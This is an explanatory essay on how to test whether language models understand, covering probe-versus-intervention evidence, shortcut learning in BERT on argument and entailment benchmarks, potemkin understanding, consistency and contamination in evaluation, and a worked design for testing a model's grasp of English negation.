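Later work on larger models has confirmed that probes can mislead. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that classified statements as true or false from the activations of the nine-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The features that mattered most to the probe and those that mattered most to the model's answers overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. Someone who looked only at the probe would have concluded that the model used a good deal of information that had little effect on its answers.

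A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model lacks some piece of understanding, because the model may use information that the probe can't find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in pictures. In the middle layers, changing the activations for the parts of the picture that contained the objects affected the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations for these parts, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

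Interventions can also be hard to interpret. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared two models that handle text and images. In Chameleon-7B, a probe found information about locations in space, and changing the activations along the same direction had the expected effect. In BAGEL, a probe also found such information, but removing it did not selectively affect spatial answers, apparently because it was entangled with the model's general abilities. The search for lasting aims faces a similar problem. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that when activations contain information about later events in a story, the model may be planning those events, or the information may just help it predict the current word.

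It is also uncertain how far the clear results from small networks apply to large models. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and the moves always determine the position. Most of what people write about is more complicated and can't be fully worked out from the text. Nanda and colleagues noted that analysing their one-layer network took a great deal of manual work, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits. The tools for large models add further uncertainty. *Circuit Tracing* follows the steps of a simplified copy, which can differ from the original, and sparse autoencoders sometimes pick out statistical artefacts instead of features that the model uses.

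Some of the small-scale findings do have counterparts in large models. Claude 3.5 Haiku has to judge when a line of text is about to reach its maximum length, although it receives tokens and cannot see the page. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that it compares the number of characters so far with the maximum by rotating its representation of one relative to the other, much as the small network adds numbers by rotating them around a circle.

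## How to test a stated kind of understanding

Sahlgren and Carlsson ended their paper by suggesting that researchers look for ways "to verify or falsify the opposing positions". They asked which criteria could separate systems that understand from mere symbol manipulators, and noted that high scores on the standard benchmarks of 2021 did not seem to satisfy the critics. But they proposed no criteria or procedure, so anyone who takes their advice and asks to what extent and in which way a model understands still needs a method to answer the question.

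### Five steps from claim to verdict

Chen and colleagues offer a procedure with five steps:

1. Say which system the claim is about, such as one trained model, or that model with a search engine.
2. Say what the system is supposed to understand.
3. Say what "understand" means here. It could mean having certain abilities, certain internal properties or both, and perhaps also a certain history or certain experiences.
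4. Check that the evidence fits this meaning and is broad enough for the claim. If it isn't, narrow the claim.
5. Give the verdict.

To show what happens without the third step, they describe four scientists arguing about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has found features of anxiety in the system's internal activity. The second points to its excellent test scores, the third to what it learned from, and the fourth to whether it can feel anxious. They could agree on all the facts and still argue, because each means something different by "understands". The dispute would matter to anyone deciding whether to let the system treat patients.

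The fourth step can easily go wrong because testers have to infer from a limited set of answers how the system would do on the many similar questions they didn't ask.

### How BERT passed a test of arguments

That inference failed badly for the reasoning test on which BERT came close to human performance. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, worked out how BERT had scored so well.

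Each item has a claim, a reason and two statements, and the task is to choose the statement that lets the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right choice is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google". The wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google", because then people who chose another search engine would still end up at Google.

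Niven and Kao trained BERT 20 times on 1,210 examples. Its best run got 77% of the test items right, compared with an average of 80% for people without training and 91% for people with it. The result surprised them because the items seem to require facts about things like monopolies and search engines, which nobody had given BERT.

The strongest cue Niven and Kao found was the word "not". It occurred in only one of the two statements in 64% of the items, and that statement was correct in 61% of those cases. When they removed the claim and the reason, leaving BERT with two statements and no argument, its best run still scored 71%. Adding back only the reason raised this by four points, and only the claim by two. Together these gains account for the 77% BERT scored with the full argument, and Niven and Kao concluded that word cues explained all of it. The sum doesn't prove this, because a model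 that weighed the argument would also score higher when given more of it.

Their other experiment is much stronger evidence. For every item, they added another with the same statements but the opposite claim. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right statement is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each statement is now right once and wrong once, so a system that looks only at the statements can do no better than 50%. BERT's best run scored 53%, and its average was 50%.

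Niven and Kao wrote that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". This conclusion is fair for a BERT trained on this dataset, but it leaves open what BERT could have learned from examples without the cues.

### When two sentences share their words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, worked in the opposite order, first guessing which shortcuts a model would take and then writing a test on which those shortcuts would fail. The task was to say whether one sentence entails another. The usual training set has almost 393,000 pairs of sentences. Among the pairs in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, they found that the first sentence entailed the second in 2,158 and did not in 261. A model could therefore do well by answering "yes" whenever the words overlapped.

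Their test, called HANS, has 30,000 pairs. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half.

| Shortcut | A pair for which it wrongly gives "yes" |
|---|---|
| Accept any sentence made from the first sentence's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Accept any unbroken stretch of the first sentence | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" |
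| Accept any complete clause in the first sentence | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" |

BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test. On HANS, BERT and three other models were nearly always right when the shortcuts worked, but most of their scores were below 10% when the shortcuts failed. BERT did somewhat better than the others, but it got none of the pairs right that only swapped two people, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". A model that guessed would be right half the time, so a model that is almost always wrong must be following some rule.

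Online workers found HANS hard too, scoring 76%, while similar workers scored 92% on ordinary pairs. Three linguists scored 97% on HANS. But the online workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "yes" (75%) or "no" (77%), so they were probably not using the shortcuts.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, and BERT did very well on HANS without getting worse at the ordinary test. To find out whether it had just memorised the new sentence patterns, they trained it again with some patterns left out. It handled several of the missing patterns, but scored 0% on passive sentences that entail the second sentence. The answer was "no" for the passives still in its training data, so BERT had probably replaced one shortcut with another.

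Both datasets have been public since 2019, so a high score from a 2026 model might only mean that it had seen the answers. SimpleBench, which has over 200 questions, including many trick questions, is a better test of how newer models handle misleading wording. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The developers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model. Nine people are too few to settle who is ahead, but the best models clearly fall for misleading wording far less often than BERT did. They may still use subtler shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for.

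### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that a correct definition may not show that a model understands a concept, even when it would show that a person does. A teacher can test whether a student understands what a haiku is by asking for a definition, without showing the student a thousand poems. This works because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, such as thinking the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and a correct definition rules these out.

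They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant string, such as a poem or a definition, as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S that only someone with the correct interpretation can answer:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

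A good exam for people contains a keystone, a set of questions that a person will get entirely right only if they understand the concept. A model may misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would, so it can answer all of those questions correctly and still be wrong on others. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the same name. Exams for people are therefore safe to use on models only if models' misunderstandings are ones that people also have.

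To look for such cases, they asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they then had it use the concept. Models failed 40% of the time at writing an example under certain constraints, and 40% of the time at editing one. When judging whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27% of the time (reported as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing). For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

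They also had models write an example of a concept, then asked them separately whether the example fit the concept. On the same scale, the rate of disagreement was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for o3-mini, so the degree of this incoherence varies between models.

The study's main weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who can define these concepts fail to use them. They give examples of mistakes that they think no such person would make, and the rhyme example is a good one. But one task was to spot psychological biases in Reddit posts, with behavioural scientists supplying the right answers. A student who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well miss it there. Rhyme also depends on sound, so a text model may have the concept of rhyme but lack good information about how some words are pronounced.

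### Right once and right every time

Another weakness of ordinary tests is that they usually give a model only one try at each question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models for consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. One question, for example, is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

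The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right both on repeated tries and across a whole family of questions. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best result on this measure was 92.4%, by GPT-6.2 Astra. The least reliable of the 18 models scored 80 percentage points lower on the strictest measure than on the most lenient.

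Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, and makes its mistakes at random, will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The questions were also harder for models than most easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question as the starting point for a family only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Their scores therefore don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, only that a single-try score can make a model look more dependable than it is.

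Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. If a model miscounts the mugs without steam, it may have understood "not" but misread the picture.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may garble a sentence in their own language, and a tourist may read out a perfect one from a phrasebook. Chen and colleagues warn that a system's performance can likewise hide its competence or exceed it.

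BERT's failure on HANS may be a case of hidden competence. BERT got none of the swapped sentences right, although its skill at matching verbs to their subjects suggests that it could tell subject from object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT most likely had this information, but that its training examples had not made clear how to use it for inference.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar case. On one test, a Llama model identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying this to their behaviour. The researchers could close part of the gap, which suggests that the model already had some of the competence it had failed to show. On another test, a Qwen model showed the opposite pattern, so the gap depends on the model and the task.

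Sometimes the test itself is faulty. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert-level questions. For 16 of them, the official answer was wrong or made no physical sense, so a correct answer would have lost marks.

With enough excuses of this kind, no failure would count against a model, so testers should check an excuse as they would any other claim. If they blame the prompt, a clearer prompt that doesn't give away the answer should remove the failure, both on the original questions and on new ones.

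A model's success can be misleading if it used a shortcut or if the questions and answers were in its training text, which researchers call contamination. As a precaution against contamination, the team behind *Humanity's Last Exam* keeps most of its questions hidden so that models can't memorise them, according to Texas A&M (2026). Another precaution is to use questions newer than the model. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) describes giving models a mathematics exam that appeared online seven months after their training data ended. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and published only about a fifth of the set. However, outsiders can't check hidden answers for errors like those in the physics questions, and a new exam may closely resemble old ones.

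A comparison between models and people is fair only if both take the test under the same conditions. It would be unfair to require a model to be right every time a question is repeated but let a person answer once. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people who saw a reasoning question again after getting it wrong were only moderately consistent in their answers. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people gave the same answer to a repeated personality question about 73% of the time, and that their answers to paraphrased values questions agreed about 85% of the time. Most of the models were more consistent than the people. The personality and values questions have no right answers, so these figures don't show how often people get easy questions wrong.

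The choice of human test-takers also matters, as the gap between online workers and linguists on HANS shows. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, whom Chen and colleagues cite, complains that researchers often compare machines with an idealised human. Buckner recommends learning from psychologists who compare animal species and try to give each species a fair chance to show what it can do.

### How much the tester decides

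*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (Sugawara and Tsugita, 2023) argues that testers make so many choices that they can exaggerate or underestimate what a system can do. They choose what counts as understanding, which skills to test, which questions to include and how to score the answers. BERT scored 77% or 53% on nearly the same arguments, depending on whether the mirror images were included. The best models on *Humanity's First Exam* scored about 97% or 86%, depending on the measure. All four scores are accurate, so someone could praise or belittle the models by choosing which ones to report.

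Sugawara and Tsugita conclude that a test only provides evidence of understanding and never defines it. They propose that a system understands language under a given condition if and only if an average observer who has seen its test results considers this probable enough. They say that this describes how we can know whether a system understands, not what understanding is. If it were a definition, BERT would have stopped understanding arguments when Niven and Kao published their paper. As a description of how we can know, the proposal is useful because it requires the people who will rely on a test to say how sure they need to be.

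To limit the tester's freedom, they borrow a checklist from educational testing and apply it to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. A tester should ask:

- whether the questions cover the skill
- whether the scoring measures it
- whether the score would hold up on similar material
- whether the skill, and not a shortcut, explains the score
- whether the score predicts success on related tests
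- whether the result is useful and safe to act on

SQuAD had problems with several of these. When other researchers wrote similar questions about newspaper articles and product reviews, systems' scores fell considerably. Adding one distracting sentence to a passage could also make a system give the wrong answer.

Trott recommends that both sides of the debate say more explicitly what would count as evidence for or against understanding. If they do so before seeing the results, neither side can later choose whichever number best supports its view.

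### A claim about negation, from start to finish

Suppose someone claims that a model understands English negation structurally. The tester first picks one version of the model and fixes its settings. The model has no search engine or other tools, but it may write out its reasoning before it answers.

The target is how words such as "not", "no" and "never" affect the inferences a sentence supports. Negation reverses some of these inferences. If Mia owns a spaniel, she owns a dog, but if she does *not* own a dog, she does *not* own a spaniel.

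"Structurally" means that the model has to draw such inferences correctly and consistently, whatever the other words in the sentence are. It doesn't have to recognise a dog, and being able to explain what "not" means is not enough. (Someone who also requires the right internal mechanism would need to add interventions on the model's features.)

In the fourth step, the tester writes questions with invented words so that the model can't rely on facts about dogs or sentences it has seen. Each item has four versions. The last two columns show how two imaginary systems that use shortcuts would answer.

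| What the model reads | Does the last sentence follow? | A system that ignores "not" | A system that takes "not" as a sign of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every blick is a dorp. Mia owns a blick. So Mia owns a dorp. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every blick is a dorp. Mia does not own a blick. So Mia does not own a dorp. | No | Yes | No |
| Every dorp is a blick. Mia owns a blick. So Mia owns a dorp. | No | No | No |
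| Every dorp is a blick. Mia does not own a blick. So Mia does not own a dorp. | Yes | No | No |

In the second version, the conclusion doesn't follow because Mia may own some other kind of dorp. A system that ignores "not" scores 50%. So does one that ignores the opening sentence about blicks and dorps, since the other two sentences occur once with each answer. Relying on word overlap doesn't help either, because all the versions have a lot of it. But a system that takes "not" as a sign of "no" scores 75%, which might look like partial understanding.

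The tester should therefore also count how many items the model gets right in all four versions. This is a demanding standard. If a model is 90% accurate on each version, and its mistakes on one version are independent of its mistakes on the others, it gets only

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

of the items right throughout, or about 66%. If all its mistakes fell on the same items, the figure would be 90%, and if no two fell on the same item, it would be 60%. A system that guessed would get about 6%.

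The test might have 200 items with different invented words, and further sets with ordinary words, with "never" and "nobody", and with two negations in one sentence. It also needs some controls:

- Hide the opening sentence. Accuracy should fall to 50%, and if it doesn't, something else is giving away the answers.
- Compare the versions with and without "not". If the model does equally badly on both, its problem is not with negation in particular.
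- Repeat the questions, and vary their wording and the order of the possible answers.
- Have the model write a sentence that follows from a negated one, or edit a sentence so that it no longer follows.
- Write the items after the model's training data ends, and keep them private until the test is over.
- Give people the same questions with the same instructions and the same number of repeats.

Before running the test, the tester has to say what would refute the claim. For example, the tester could require the model to get at least 90% of the items right throughout. The claim would fail if all three of these held: the model fell well short of 90% on the items with "not" but did well on the versions without it, people could answer the negated versions, and clearer instructions didn't help the model. If the model succeeded with "not" but failed with "never" and "nobody", the tester would have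 to reject the claim about English negation, but could still make a narrower one about "not". If people failed too, the questions might be at fault. If the model's accuracy stayed high with the opening sentence hidden, the results would not be evidence for or against the claim.

The 90% threshold is a choice that should depend on the purpose. A hospital that wants a model to read notes such as "no sign of a fracture" might require a much higher score. Chance also affects the score, so a result close to the threshold would call for more items. With 200 items, a model whose true rate is 66% could easily score anywhere from 59% to 73%.

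Suppose the model gets 94% of the items with one negation right throughout, and people get 88%. With two negations, the model gets 66% and people get 70%. We could then conclude that this version of the model, without tools, draws the right inferences from single negations in short English sentences at least as consistently as the people tested. The claim about negation in general would need more support, because the model fell below the 90% standard on sentences with two negations, even though people did too.

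### A sample profile

Testers can use the same procedure for other kinds of understanding and combine the results in a profile. The profile below is for an imaginary model, and its numbers are invented.

| Kind of understanding | What the model has to do | Model, single tries | Model, all four versions | People, all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Draw inferences from sentences with one negation | 98% | 94% | 88% |
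| Structural | Draw inferences from sentences with two negations | 90% | 66% | 70% |
| Referential | Pick out the object in a photograph that fits a description | 91% | 74% | 97% |
| Social | Tell whether a remark is a request | 93% | 81% | 90% |
| Performative | Carry out instructions in a simulated kitchen | 70% | 41% | 92% |

This model does about as well as people at drawing inferences from negated sentences but much worse than people at carrying out instructions. The 41% result on instructions would not by itself show that the model misunderstood them, since it may have understood them but planned badly.
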